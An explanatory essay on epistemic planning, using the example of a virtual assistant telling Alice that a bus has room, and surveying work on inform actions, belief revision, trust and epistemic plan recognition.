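# Helping an agent by informing it: epistemic actions that make a better plan executable in its own beliefs

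## A better plan that the actor's beliefs rule out

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that computes sequences of actions leading to a goal. In the simplest version, one agent changes the physical world, as when a robot fetches a parcel. Epistemic planning also covers knowledge and belief, so a plan can include asking a question, looking inside a box or telling somebody a fact. It can be used to plan how to help someone. People act on what they believe, so someone with a mistaken belief may pass over a good course of action, and somebody who knows better can sometimes correct that belief with one sentence.

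Shvo and McIlraith (2019) describe such a case in *Towards Empathetic Planning*. Alice has panic disorder and agoraphobia. She will not board a crowded bus, so she walks to work. Another bus on a similar route is nearly empty, but Alice believes it is always crowded, while her virtual assistant knows it isn't.

The times below are illustrative, since Shvo and McIlraith give no travel times. Walking takes Alice 40 minutes. Line 1 takes 15 minutes and is crowded. Line 2 takes 20 minutes and has room, but Alice believes it is crowded. Telling her one fact takes 1 minute. Alice is the actor, the agent who has the goal. The assistant is the helper, the agent that furthers the actor's goal by informing her or acting for her.

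### Three helpers

If the helper plans only with Alice's beliefs, it finds that she can board neither of the two bus lines and recommends walking. Alice can follow this advice, but it doesn't help her, because she would have walked anyway.

Suppose the helper ignores Alice's aversion to crowds and assumes she shares its model of the world. It compares the 15-, 20- and 40-minute options and sends her to line 1. Alice cannot take the crowded bus, so she walks after all and loses the time she spent at the stop. Shvo and McIlraith call such a helper "sympathetic", in contrast to an "empathetic" one that plans from Alice's point of view.

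The helper that does her some good knows that line 2 has room and also knows that Alice thinks otherwise. It tells her, which takes 1 minute, and she rides for 20. That makes 21 minutes, or 19 fewer than walking. (The same knowledge of her beliefs would help somebody who wanted to manipulate her, as Shvo and McIlraith acknowledge.)

The sympathetic helper would still fail if it took Alice's panic disorder into account. It would rule out line 1 and choose line 2, which it knows has room. But it would still assume that Alice knows everything it knows, so telling her would seem to add a minute for no benefit. It would therefore plan for her to take line 2 in 20 minutes instead of 21, and Alice, who doesn't know that line 2 has room, would walk. The helper will only plan to inform Alice if it keeps a record of her beliefs separate from its own.

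The helper could also just say "take line 2" and leave out the fact. In some passages, Shvo and McIlraith have the assistant do roughly this. It works if Alice infers that the helper wouldn't suggest a crowded bus. Otherwise, she still believes she can't follow the suggestion.

### States, actions and costs

A state describes the world at a given moment, and an action turns one state into another. An action's precondition is what must hold before an agent can carry it out, and its effect is what it changes. A goal is a condition on the final state, and a plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one that satisfies the goal.

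*A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2017) explains these terms with the example of a father who wants his daughter's birthday present at home and wrapped by the next day. The present is at the post office. He has to be there to pick it up, and he has to be holding it to wrap it, so the preconditions settle most of the order: go to the post office, pick up the present, go home, wrap it.

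In Alice's case, the initial state is that she is at home, line 1 is crowded and line 2 has room. The goal is that she is at work. For her, taking a bus has the precondition that the bus isn't crowded. One could instead let her board any bus and assign a high cost to the crowded ones. Shvo and McIlraith do something similar for another character, 91-year-old Rose, who is hard of hearing and ashamed to ask people to speak up. Rose can ask, so the plan in which she asks stays available but has a higher cost. For Alice, they treat taking the crowded bus as a plan she cannot execute.

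Either way, the aversion is a fact about Alice that no announcement about buses will remove. Her belief about line 2, however, is wrong, and the helper can correct it.

A planner ranks plans by plan cost, where lower is better. Shvo and McIlraith count the actions in the plan. This would give the wrong result in the bus example as it stands, because walking is one action while telling Alice and then riding is two, so the planner would choose the walk unless the modeller had split it into several actions. Measuring cost in minutes avoids this.

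### False belief and ignorance

To plan for Alice, the helper needs a way to represent what she believes. The usual way is to list the ways things could be, which logicians call worlds, and mark those that the agent considers possible. The agent believes a statement if it is true in all of the marked worlds. Bolander varies his example so that there are two post offices and the father doesn't know which has the parcel. He considers two worlds possible. He is at home in both, so he knows that he is at home. In each world the parcel is at one of the two offices, so he knows that it is at one of them. But it is at a different office in each world, so he doesn't know where to go.

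For Alice only two facts are in play, whether line 1 is crowded and whether line 2 is. This gives four worlds, which can be written as pairs with line 1 first:

- (crowded, crowded)
- (crowded, room)
- (room, crowded)
- (room, room)

The actual world is (crowded, room), but Alice considers only (crowded, crowded) possible. Her belief about line 2 is false, so her set of possible worlds does not contain the actual one. If she were merely ignorant about line 2, the set would contain both (crowded, crowded) and the actual world, (crowded, room).

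She will not plan to take line 2 in either condition. An agent can count on an action only if its precondition holds in every world the agent considers possible, and in both conditions she considers it possible that line 2 is crowded. The two conditions still call for different treatment.

If Alice doesn't know whether the bus is full, she has a reason to check. She could go to the stop, board if there is room and walk if there isn't, much as the father can try one post office and then the other. If she is certain that the bus is full, she sees no point in checking, and she could keep walking for years while the bus runs half empty. A helper is most useful in this case, because nothing in Alice's own planning will lead her to discover her mistake.

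Telling her works differently too. When an ignorant Alice learns that line 2 has room, she strikes out the worlds where it is crowded, which leaves (crowded, room). The Alice of the example would strike out the only world she had. With no worlds left, every statement is trivially true in all of them, so she would count as believing everything, including that the bus is full and that it isn't. She has to give up her old belief to accept the new one. Logicians call this belief revision, which means changing a set of beliefs to accept new information that may contradict it, while keeping the set consistent. The problem doesn't arise in Bolander's basic formalism because it describes knowledge, in which the actual world is always among those the agent considers possible. Shvo and McIlraith use a logic of belief so that agents can be wrong.

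They also mention that Alice might not know about the other bus. Then riding it isn't among the actions she plans with, and telling her that it has room won't help much until she learns that it exists and where it goes. A model of an actor's beliefs therefore has to include both the facts and the action rules that she takes to be true.

### Executable in the world, executable in her model

A plan is executable in the world if each step's precondition holds when that step is reached, and executable in the actor's model if the actor believes at that point that the step is possible. At line 2, the precondition holds, but Alice does not believe the step is possible.

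| Plan | Minutes | Executable in the world? | Executable in Alice's model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| Take line 1 | 15 | No, it is crowded | No |
| Take line 2, with nobody telling her anything | 20 | Yes | No |
| Hear that line 2 has room, then take it | 21 | Yes | Yes |

The last row depends on the words "when its turn comes". Alice at first believes that line 2 is crowded. By the time she has to board, the helper has told her otherwise and, assuming she believes the helper, she has changed her mind. Informing her prepares for boarding just as picking up the present prepares for wrapping it, except that informing supplies a belief.

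In another of Shvo and McIlraith's scenarios, the actor has the reverse problem, a plan that works in her beliefs but fails in the world. Alice wants to go downtown and is sitting on a bus that she believes is headed there, but it is headed uptown. If the helper tells her where the bus is going, she learns that her plan will fail, but she doesn't yet have a good one. In the scenario, the assistant suggests that she get off and take the correct bus.

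### Two meanings of "epistemic action"

In planning research, an epistemic action, such as telling or looking, changes what some agent believes or knows, while an ontic action, such as boarding a bus, changes the physical world. Some actions do both. When Bolander's father tries to pick up the parcel at the first post office, he either gets it or finds out that it is at the other one.

Cognitive scientists often use "epistemic action" in a different sense. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, studied people playing Tetris, a video game in which the player fits falling shapes together. Players turned the shapes more often than they needed to in order to place them. Kirsh and Maglio argued that the extra turns made the players' thinking easier, because turning a shape on the screen and looking at it is quicker than turning it in one's head. In their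 sense, an epistemic action is a physical action that an agent performs to reduce its own mental work.

Alice would perform an epistemic action of this kind if she laid two timetables side by side to compare them. The helper's remark about line 2 is an epistemic action only in the planners' sense, because Alice is good at working out her route but starts from a false premise.

### Speech acts as steps in a plan

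The idea that a remark can be a step in a plan is older than epistemic planning. The philosopher J. L. Austin argued in 1962 that people perform actions such as requesting and warning when they speak, and in 1969 John Searle set out conditions for performing them successfully. Cohen and Perrault (1979), in *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts*, then wrote requesting and informing as planning operators, which describe actions by their preconditions and effects. This let a planner combine speaking and moving about in a single plan.

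Their INFORM operator requires that the speaker believe the statement, and its only effect is that the hearer comes to believe that the speaker believes it. A separate operator, CONVINCE, gets the hearer from there to believing the statement herself. Cohen and Perrault separate the two because a hearer can understand an assertion and refuse to accept it. In Alice's case, the helper plans backwards from the goal of her believing that line 2 has room. CONVINCE would achieve this if she believed that the helper thinks so. INFORM would give her that belief about the helper, because the helper does think line 2 has room.

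Cohen and Perrault admit that their CONVINCE operator succeeds too easily, because the hearer needs no reasons to believe a statement, only the belief that the speaker believes it. They point out the odd result that a speaker who has lied successfully can then adopt the lie himself because the hearer now believes it.

*Speech Acts as a Basis for Understanding Dialogue Coherence* (Perrault, Allen and Cohen) describes a program called OSCAR that planned speech acts of this kind. In one example, OSCAR is outside a closed door and the user is inside. OSCAR wants to get in, but opening the door takes a key, and OSCAR believes that the user doesn't know where the key is. So it can plan to say, "Please open the door. The key is in the closet." The second sentence gives the user a belief she needs to act, as the news about line 2 does for Alice, but here the goal is OSCAR's.

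Perrault and colleagues illustrate help with somebody else's goal using an information clerk at a railway station. A passenger asks when the next train to Montreal leaves, and the clerk answers, "At 6:15 at Gate 7." The clerk assumes that people who ask about trains want either to board one or to meet one, and concludes that this passenger wants to board. The passenger has to be at the right gate to do that and may not know which it is, so the clerk mentions it without being asked. Perrault and colleagues regard this as a general part of cooperation, in which one agent detects obstacles in the plan he believes another agent holds, and may then try to overcome them. In another of their examples, a driver asks for the nearest service station and hears that it's closed, where "Two blocks east" would have answered the question but led to a useless trip.

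According to a later paper, *Inferring Domain Plans In Question-Answering*, such systems inferred plans by assuming that the questioner and the system had identical beliefs about the actions in question, so they had no principled way to respond when a question arose from a plan that couldn't work. For example, Alice, on the uptown bus, might ask how many stops remain until downtown. A system that assumes she shares its beliefs about where the bus goes will have trouble inferring why she asked.

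The clerk's method is harder to apply to Alice's trip to work. The passenger already plans to take the train, and the clerk can find and fill the gap in that plan. Alice plans to walk, which will get her to work in 40 minutes with no obstacle. A helper that inspects only this plan will find nothing to tell her. To get her onto line 2, it has to search the plans she never considered and work out which belief kept her from considering them.

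## Writing informing into a planning domain as an action

A planner can work this out if the planning problem contains an action that changes what Alice believes, and if her own steps depend on what she believes. Both can be written as ordinary preconditions and effects, as long as these can describe beliefs as well as buses.

### The planning problem

*Resolving Misconceptions about the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind* (Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, 2022) defines a multi-agent epistemic planning problem as a triple ⟨Q, I, G⟩. Q is the domain, which consists of sets of atoms, actions and agents. An atom is a basic fact that can be true or false, such as "line 2 has room". I describes the initial state, and G is the goal. The initial state, the goal, and the preconditions and effects of actions may all mention beliefs, whereas in ordinary planning they concern the physical world.

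An action has a precondition and a list of conditional effects. Each conditional effect pairs a condition with a result. If the condition holds when the agent acts, the result holds afterwards. An effect that always occurs has a condition that is trivially true.

The operator B represents belief. B_Alice p means that Alice believes p, and p can itself be a statement about somebody's belief. For instance, B_Helper B_Alice ¬room(2) means that the helper believes that Alice believes that line 2 has no room (¬ means "not"). This formula has a belief depth of two because it has one B inside another.

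A single set of possible worlds was enough to describe one agent's beliefs, but with several agents, the model has to specify which worlds each agent considers possible at each world. The helper believes that Alice believes p if and only if, at every world the helper considers possible, p is true in all the worlds Alice would consider possible there.

Shvo and colleagues assume that belief obeys four axioms, which logicians call KD45 after their labels:

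| Axiom | Formula | An everyday reading |
|---|---|---|
| K | If B p and B (p → q), then B q | Alice believes that line 2 is crowded, and that if it is crowded she can't ride it. So she believes that she can't ride it. |
| D | If B p, then not B ¬p | Alice believes that line 2 is crowded, so she doesn't also believe that it isn't. |
| 4 | If B p, then B B p | Alice believes that line 2 is crowded, and she believes that she believes it. |
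| 5 | If not B p, then B ¬B p | Alice has no belief that line 2 runs on Sundays, and she believes that she has none. |

Knowledge obeys these axioms and one more, T, under which whatever an agent knows is true. Fabiano (2021) explains in *Comprehensive Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning* that dropping T gives the logic of belief. Without T, Alice can be wrong about line 2.

Axiom K is an idealisation, since it makes Alice draw every conclusion that follows from what she believes. A real person might hear that line 2 has room and not connect it with her trip to work. The modelled Alice always makes the connection, so a message that is enough for her may be too terse for a real person.

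### The inform action

Shvo and colleagues introduce their inform action with a rescue scenario. Bob needs a medical kit and believes that it is in room A. A robot believes that it is in room B. The robot can tell Bob that the kit is not in room A, and in general, when a speaker tells a hearer p, the action looks like this:

- Precondition: B_Speaker p
- Effect: B_Speaker B_Hearer p

The statement p can also be about a belief. For example, if a third person, Mary, wrongly thinks Bob knows where the kit is, the robot can tell her that Bob believes it is in room A.

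Cohen and Perrault used two operators, INFORM and CONVINCE, to model how a hearer comes to believe a remark. The informing action in this section does this in one step, which simplifies planning but relies on several assumptions.

The precondition assumes that the speaker is sincere. Shvo and colleagues describe this as enforcing truthful communication, but it only guarantees that the speaker believes what it says. A helper with an out-of-date seat count could tell Alice something false in good faith. (A helper without this precondition could also lie, which a later section takes up.)

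The effect depends on the hearer trusting the speaker. Shvo and colleagues acknowledge that agents in their model believe others find what they say trustworthy. Alice therefore accepts the news about line 2 even though she was certain of the opposite.

The action's effect is also unconditional, so informing works whether or not the hearer is paying attention. Elsewhere in their model, agents notice an action if they are where it happens. That rule suits conversation in a room better than phone messages, which can go unnoticed even when the phone is nearby.

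Finally, the effect of the action is that the helper believes Alice believes p, whether or not she does. The effect takes this form because the planner that Shvo and colleagues use reasons from the point of view of a single agent. If Alice never sees the message, the helper will carry on with the plan as if she had.

### The bus domain

In the bus example, the agents are the helper and Alice. The atoms are that Alice is at home, that she is at work, that line 1 has room and that line 2 has room. The goal is that she is at work. The actions are as follows, with a cost in minutes for each:

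| Action | Precondition | Effect | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk | Alice is at home | Alice is at work | 40 |
| ride(1) | Alice is at home, room(1), B_Alice room(1) | Alice is at work | 15 |
| ride(2) | Alice is at home, room(2), B_Alice room(2) | Alice is at work | 20 |
| inform(1) | B_Helper room(1) | B_Helper B_Alice room(1) | 1 |
| inform(2) | B_Helper room(2) | B_Helper B_Alice room(2) | 1 |

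The helper does the planning, so it checks every precondition against its own beliefs. For ride(2), it has to believe that Alice is at home, that line 2 has room, and that Alice believes line 2 has room.

In the initial state, the helper believes that Alice is at home, that line 1 is crowded and that line 2 has room. It also believes that Alice thinks both lines are crowded. For line 2, this gives:

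B_Helper room(2) and B_Helper B_Alice ¬room(2)

Shvo and McIlraith's formula for their version of the example reverses these two beliefs. In it, the helper believes that the bus is crowded and that Alice believes it isn't. Their text makes clear that they mean the opposite. This matters if somebody copies the formula into a planner, because a helper that thinks line 2 is crowded will let Alice walk.

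The planner can now work backwards from the goal. Walking would achieve it in 40 minutes. Riding line 1 would take 15, but the helper believes that line 1 is crowded, and no action in the table empties a bus. Riding line 2 would take 20. Two of its three preconditions already hold, but the third, that Alice believes line 2 has room, does not. The action inform(2) would give her that belief, and the helper can perform it because it believes that line 2 has room. The plan is therefore inform(2) followed by ride(2), which takes 1 + 20 = 21 minutes, and the planner finds it without a separate instruction to correct Alice's mistake.

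### What the belief precondition does

The result depends on the clause B_Alice room(2) in the precondition of ride(2). The next table compares three plans with and without it:

| Plan | Minutes | Number of actions | Possible with the clause? | Possible without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walk | 40 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| ride(2) | 20 | 1 | No | Yes |
| inform(2), ride(2) | 21 | 2 | Yes | Yes |

Without the clause, the fastest plan is ride(2) alone, because informing Alice first would add a minute. The planner then makes the same mistake as the helper that assumes Alice knows what it knows.

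With the clause, informing and riding is better than walking because it takes 21 minutes rather than 40, though counting actions instead would favor walking, which takes one action rather than two.

The precondition of ride(2) must also keep the plain fact room(2). If it required only Alice's belief that the bus had room, the planner would treat a ride on a full bus as possible whenever she held that belief, and she would learn that the bus was full only when she tried to board.

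A general rule can replace the separate belief clause in each action. Bolander requires that an agent following a plan always knows that the next action is applicable, which he calls "knowledge of preconditions". He also describes how this requirement leads one agent to inform another. The father phones an employee at the first post office and tells her that he wants the parcel, which is at the second. She knows that he doesn't know where it is, and that he can't fetch it until he does. If she adopts his goal, she can plan to tell him where to go, although he hasn't asked.

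In *Epistemic Proactivity via Reasoning about Beliefs and Expectations using Plausibility Models*, Bolander and Grosinger define a version of the rule for belief. An action is "subjectively applicable" for an agent if, given her beliefs about the world and the action, she believes that it can be carried out. If she wrongly believes that a box is locked, opening it is applicable but not subjectively applicable for her. The same is true of boarding line 2 for Alice.

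Shvo and McIlraith leave the requirement implicit. They define a solution as a cheapest plan that reaches Alice's goal according to the helper's beliefs, and their partial model of the example contains no boarding action. They explain in prose that the helper must inform Alice to make the plan executable in her model. A planner that follows their definition will inform her only if the domain makes boarding depend on what she believes.

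In the rescue scenario, Shvo and colleagues put belief into the goal rather than into the preconditions of Bob's action. Bob's action of picking up the kit depends on where he and the kit are, not on what he believes. The goal is for the robot and Bob to agree on whether Bob's plan will work. The robot achieves this by telling him that the kit isn't in room A, since they then agree that his plan will fail, but Bob still doesn't know where the kit is. A belief precondition avoids this problem because the goal remains the actor's own, and the helper speaks only if that helps the actor reach it.

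The belief precondition may be too strict if Alice doesn't know whether line 2 has room. To let her go and check, the domain would need another action, "board if there is room", like the father's attempts to pick up the parcel.

### A hearer who is certain of the opposite

The inform action stipulates that the hearer ends up believing p. Dynamic epistemic logic, the framework that Bolander uses, instead derives her new beliefs from her old ones and from what she observes. It represents an action as an event model. An event model lists the events that might be taking place, each with a precondition and an effect, and specifies which events each agent can't tell apart.

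The new worlds after an action are all the pairs of an old world and an event whose precondition holds in it. An agent can't tell two new worlds apart if she couldn't tell apart either their old worlds or their events. For example, the father could phone the employee to ask whether the parcel is at her office. The possible events are that she says yes, says no or says she doesn't know. He hears the answer, so he can tell these events apart, and after the call he can also tell apart the two worlds he was unsure about.

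A plain public announcement that line 2 has room is a single event whose precondition is that line 2 has room. Worlds in which line 2 is crowded fail this precondition, so the update removes them. If Alice was certain that line 2 is crowded, she is left with no worlds and therefore believes everything.

This violates axiom D. Engesser, Herzig and Perrotin (2024) note in *Towards Epistemic-Doxastic Planning with Observation and Revision* that the same thing happens if an agent with a false belief checks for herself. If Alice walked to the stop and saw the empty seats, the resulting model would still break the axioms.

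In the bus domain, the fault could go unnoticed. If Alice believes everything, she believes that line 2 has room, so the planner would still return 21 minutes. But suppose that a third line also had room and that Alice believed it was crowded too. In this broken model, telling her only about line 2 would satisfy every belief precondition in the domain, including the belief that line 3 has room, so the helper might send her there.

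#### Overwriting the old belief

The planner that Shvo and colleagues use avoids the problem by storing a list of simple statements instead of worlds. Each statement is an atom or its negation, possibly with "believes" or "doesn't believe" operators in front. When the helper informs Alice, the planner adds the statement that she believes line 2 has room. It also enforces the KD45 axioms, so it deletes the statement that she believes the opposite.

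The drawback is that the list can't contain beliefs with "or" in them. Bolander's father believes that the parcel is at one office or the other but has no belief about which, and this planner can't represent that. Overwriting Alice's old belief also doesn't change anything else she had concluded from it. If she had inferred that line 2 is crowded on the way home too, she will keep believing it unless the modeller adds an effect to remove it.

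#### Revision and update

Shvo and McIlraith's definitions work with arbitrary formulas and use two operations, belief revision and belief update. Revision handles new information about an unchanged world, and update handles a change in the world. A remark about line 2 can require either, depending on whose beliefs one is computing. Alice revises her beliefs about the bus, because it had room all along and she was wrong. The helper updates its beliefs about Alice, because it was right about what she believed and she has since changed her mind.

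The inform action looks simple because it describes the change from the helper's side, where there is no contradiction. It states the outcome of Alice's revision but omits the revision itself, which is the difficult part.

Logic alone doesn't determine which old beliefs Alice gives up, so a theory of revision has to. If she believes that line 2 is always crowded and hears that it has room today, she could conclude either that today is an exception or that she was wrong about the line altogether.

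#### Plausibility orderings

One can rank the worlds by how plausible the agent finds them. She then believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds she can't rule out. The less plausible worlds stay in the model, so she can use them to revise her beliefs when she turns out to be wrong.

Bolander and Grosinger's recent work uses such rankings to let a robot correct a person's false beliefs. Hanna is about to put sugar in her coffee, but the dispenser contains salt. She ranks the world where it contains sugar above the world where it contains salt. They use "belief" to mean something she would act on without hesitation, so if she were unsure, she would rank the two equally. When the robot tells her that the dispenser contains salt, every world with salt moves ahead of every world without it, and the order within each group stays the same. Hanna now believes that the dispenser contains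 salt, though no worlds have been deleted.

Alice's case has four worlds, which are again pairs with line 1 first. Suppose she ranks them like this, starting with the most plausible:

1. (crowded, crowded)
2. (crowded, room)
3. (room, crowded)
4. (room, room)

The helper tells her that line 2 has room, and the worlds where this is true move to the front:

1. (crowded, room)
2. (room, room)
3. (crowded, crowded)
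4. (room, crowded)

She now believes that line 2 has room and still believes that line 1 is crowded, which is correct on both counts.

But Alice might think the two lines fill up together, because the same commuters use both. Then (room, room) would come second in her original ranking, ahead of (crowded, room). The same true remark would make (room, room) the most plausible world, so she would believe both lines have room. Line 1 is five minutes faster, so she might go there and find it crowded. The overwriting method can't predict this, because it changes only her belief about line 2.

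To use a ranking, the helper therefore has to know what Alice believes now and what she would believe if she turned out to be wrong. It could not learn all of this from watching her walk to work every day.

Bolander and Grosinger also point out that a correction comes as a surprise. In the world Hanna finds most plausible, the dispenser contains sugar, so nobody could sincerely tell her that it contains salt. Judged from her current beliefs, the announcement can't happen, so any statement about what would follow it is trivially true. They therefore apply the announcement first and then evaluate what Hanna expects, using a separate expectation operator that they add to the logic.

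Likewise, Alice couldn't include "hear from the helper that line 2 has room" in a plan of her own, because she believes there is no such news to hear. The helper has to plan the remark and then work out what she would do after hearing it.

#### Tracking whether a belief is true

Engesser and colleagues avoid rankings. For each agent and each fact, their language records two things: whether the agent has a true belief about the fact, and whether she has a "mere" belief about it, meaning a belief that falls short of knowledge. There are four combinations:

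| True belief? | Mere belief? | The agent's attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | She observes the fact, and so knows it |
| Yes | Yes | She has a lucky belief |
| No | Yes | She has a false belief |
| No | No | She has no belief |

They illustrate this with the Sally-Anne task, which psychologists use to test whether children can reason about false beliefs. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, so she no longer observes it. Her belief that it is in the basket is now lucky. Anne then moves the marble to a box, and Sally's belief becomes false although nothing in her mind has changed. If Sally looks again, both entries flip and she observes where the marble is. The method doesn't need to rank worlds, and finding a plan is no harder in principle than in classical planning.

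The language has actions for starting and stopping observation, but none for telling. Engesser and colleagues assume that nobody acquires a new belief without observation. Their approach would suit a helper that showed Alice a live picture of the seats on line 2. One could extend it to telling by letting a true remark produce what they call a lucky belief. If line 2 filled up before Alice reached the stop, she would go on believing the remark that there was room, whereas the live picture would show her the change.

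Engesser and colleagues mention as a limitation that, in their language, an agent that observes that another isn't observing some fact must also know whether the other has a lucky belief, a false belief or no belief about it. A helper that saw that Alice wasn't watching the bus would therefore know whether she was mistaken about it, which in practice the helper has to find out.

### Who hears the message

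The action language mA*, developed by Baral and colleagues, sorts agents by how much of an action they observe. Suppose Alice reads the helper's message at breakfast. She is a full observer. Her husband sees her reading a message about line 2 but can't see what it says. He is a partial observer, because he realises that she now has an answer about whether line 2 has room but doesn't learn the answer himself. A friend who usually joins Alice on the walk is oblivious. The friend believes that nothing has happened, so she still wrongly believes that Alice will walk, and she will wait for her.

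Bolander's model of a phone call has the same three groups. The people on the line hear everything, some bystanders hear the question but not the answer, and everybody else thinks no call took place. Because the last group ends up with false beliefs, a logic of knowledge can no longer describe the situation.

People can also be wrong about who is observing. In a variant of the Sally-Anne task, Sally secretly watches through a window while Anne moves the marble, and Anne wrongly thinks Sally still believes it is in the basket. According to Engesser and colleagues, the original mA* can't represent this, but a revised version from 2022 can. Alice's husband would make the same kind of mistake if he thought she hadn't seen the message.

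Fabiano compares two ways of specifying such effects. Some languages derive everybody's new beliefs from who observes the action, but offer only a few fixed types of action. Others let the modeller write out each effect on each agent's beliefs. This allows any kind of action, but the modeller can easily forget an effect or get one wrong, especially when beliefs are about other beliefs. The planner of Shvo and colleagues falls in between, since the modeller writes the main effects and the planner adds the beliefs of agents in the same place.

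In the bus domain, a conditional effect is enough to model attention. inform(2) would change Alice's belief only if she is looking at her phone. If she isn't, the planner first has to add an action that gets her to look, such as making the phone ring.

### A hearer who distrusts the speaker

Trust can be a condition in the same way, so that Alice comes to believe the remark only if she trusts the helper about buses. Alternatively, the domain can use Cohen and Perrault's two steps, in which Alice first learns from the remark that the helper believes line 2 has room, and then comes to believe it herself if she trusts the helper.

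In Bolander and Grosinger's model, Hanna's trust is part of the event model for the announcement, which ranks the event in which the robot's statement is true above the one in which it is false. When this ranking conflicts with her ranking of the worlds, the ranking of the events takes precedence, so she changes her mind. A different ranking of the events represents a different attitude. If Alice ranks them equally, the remark doesn't change her beliefs. If she thinks the helper is a liar, she ranks the event in which the statement is false higher. Being told that line 2 has room would then convince her that it is crowded, even if she had no opinion before.

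Fabiano argues in his 2021 paper that existing languages for epistemic planning could not fully deal with trust, dishonesty and deception. He proposes including agents' "attitudes" in the description of an action, so that hearers can react differently to the same announcement.

If Alice doesn't trust the helper, the planner has to find another way to satisfy the precondition of ride(2). The helper could show her the live picture, or ask somebody she trusts to tell her. Each of these is a further action that would take time, and would be worth taking as long as it added less than 20 minutes to the ride. If no such action is available, the best plan left is the 40-minute walk.

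## Working out what the actor believes and wants

The 21-minute plan depends on the helper knowing that Alice thinks line 2 is crowded and that she wants to get to work. So far the modeller has supplied both facts. A real helper would have to estimate them, mostly from what it sees her do, and then use the estimate to plan as she would.

### Planning as Alice would

Projection means extracting from the helper's beliefs the part that describes the actor's beliefs. Shvo and McIlraith define it with a short rule. If a formula has the form B_Alice ψ, its projection is ψ. Any other formula has no projection and drops out. In the bus example, leaving off the B_Helper that stands in front of everything the helper believes, this gives:

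| The helper believes | After projection |
|---|---|
| Alice is at home | (drops out) |
| ¬room(1) | (drops out) |
| room(2) | (drops out) |
| B_Alice (Alice is at home) | Alice is at home |
| B_Alice ¬room(1) | ¬room(1) |
| B_Alice ¬room(2) | ¬room(2) |

The right-hand column shows the world as the helper thinks Alice sees it. A belief about a belief loses its outer level, so "Alice believes that her husband believes she will walk" becomes "her husband believes she will walk".

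The rule covers everything that follows from the helper's beliefs, including formulas the modeller never listed. Suppose the helper believes Alice thinks that buses are crowded on school days and that today is a school day. It follows that she thinks the buses are crowded today, and projection keeps this too. Infinitely many formulas follow from any set of beliefs, so a program has to generate only the relevant ones.

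The helper projects the actions in the same way, by stripping B_Alice from their preconditions and effects. In the bus domain, the effect of walk is that Alice is at work, with no B_Alice in front, so projection would delete it and leave an action that achieves nothing. The modeller therefore has to add a second effect, that Alice believes she is at work. *Epistemic Plan Recognition* (Shvo, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives each action a separate description for each agent, which also allows for an actor who is wrong about what an action does. For example, Alice might wrongly think that line 2 goes to the harbour.

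The helper then runs a planner on the projected beliefs and actions, with Alice's goal. Encouragingly, the best plan it finds is the 40-minute walk, which is what Alice does.

### How accurate the projection has to be

Shvo and McIlraith state a condition for the helper's picture of Alice to be good enough:

Π*proj = Π*ACT

Π*proj is the set of optimal plans that the helper finds from the projected beliefs. Π*ACT is the set of optimal plans that Alice would find from her actual beliefs and abilities. If the two sets are equal, Shvo and McIlraith call the helper "selectively task-empathetic". The condition concerns one task, so the helper can meet it and still be wrong about Alice's beliefs on other matters.

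The helper usually can't check this condition, because computing Π*ACT requires Alice's true beliefs and action rules, which Shvo and McIlraith say are typically not accessible to the helper. The helper can predict that Alice will walk and then see her do so, but that shows only one plan, and the condition covers all the plans she would consider equally good.

Meeting the condition also doesn't guarantee that the helper will help. Suppose Alice has no idea that line 2 goes to her work, while the helper thinks that she knows this and that she believes the bus is crowded. Her best plan is to walk, and the helper projects the same plan, so the condition holds. The helper tells her that line 2 has room. She still walks, and arrives after 41 minutes instead of 40. Shvo and McIlraith claim that a helper that meets the condition will find a plan at least as good as Alice's own, but this also requires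 the helper to be right about what she would do after hearing the news.

They write that an assistive agent should be uncertain about the actor's values and beliefs and should keep trying to improve its model of her, but they leave this uncertainty out of their computations. They assume that the helper is omniscient and has an accurate approximation of her preferences, and they leave inferring her goal to plan recognition.

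### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Plan recognition is planning in reverse: an observer sees some of an actor's actions and infers her plan and goal. In epistemic plan recognition, the observer does this from its beliefs about the actor's beliefs. Shvo, Klassen and colleagues start from a list of possible goals and a sequence of observations, each of which consists of an action, some facts seen right after it, or both. For each goal, their algorithm runs an epistemic planner twice. One run finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed behaviour and reaches the goal in the actor's beliefs. The other finds the cheapest plan that reaches the goal without that behaviour. Δ is the cost of the first plan minus the cost of the second, and the probability of the observations O given the goal G is approximately

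P(O | G) ≈ e^(−βΔ) / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

where β is a positive constant that controls how strictly the observer expects the actor to choose cheap plans. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each goal. Shvo and colleagues give all goals the same prior probability.

The result can depend heavily on what the observer thinks the actor believes. Suppose a helper sees Alice walking towards her office, and β is 0.1 per minute. If the helper knows she thinks both buses are crowded, it finds no way for her to get to work without walking, so Δ is minus infinity and P(O | G) is 1. If it assumes she knows about line 2, it compares a 40-minute walk with a 20-minute ride, so Δ is 20 and P(O | G) is only 0.12. In that case, it may well conclude that she isn't going to work and is perhaps heading for a café on the way.

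Shvo and colleagues tested this kind of mistake on 20 simulated search-and-rescue problems. Eve needs help and heads for the spot where she believes a colleague is, but the colleague has moved. Bob watches her and has to work out where she is going. In one version he knows that Eve is mistaken, and in the other he wrongly believes that she knows where the colleague is now. These are the percentages of problems in which he gave the highest probability to her true destination:

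| Share of Eve's actions that Bob saw | Bob knows she is mistaken | Bob thinks she is informed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 30% | 100% | 15% |

The Bob who was wrong about Eve's beliefs did barely better after seeing three times as much of her behaviour. The test favoured the other Bob, because Eve followed an optimal plan and his beliefs about her were exactly right. Accuracy also depends on finding optimal plans, because Δ is a difference between their costs. In two other simulated domains, the true goal was among the top-ranked goals in 85 to 100% of problems when the planner found optimal plans, and in 32 to 88% when it returned any workable plan.

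#### Whose mistake is it?

Shvo and colleagues distinguish two cases in which an observer finds that an actor's plan won't work. A plan is ill-formed if it reaches the goal in the actor's beliefs but not in the observer's. It is incoherent if it reaches the goal in neither's beliefs.

In one example, a woman buys a cake for a party and sets off for the wrong address. If the observer knows that she has the wrong address, it can recognize that her plan is ill-formed and should tell her the right address. If the observer thinks she has the right address, her route makes no sense even given the beliefs it attributes to her. The observer should then suspect that its model of her is wrong and try to improve it, for example by asking her.

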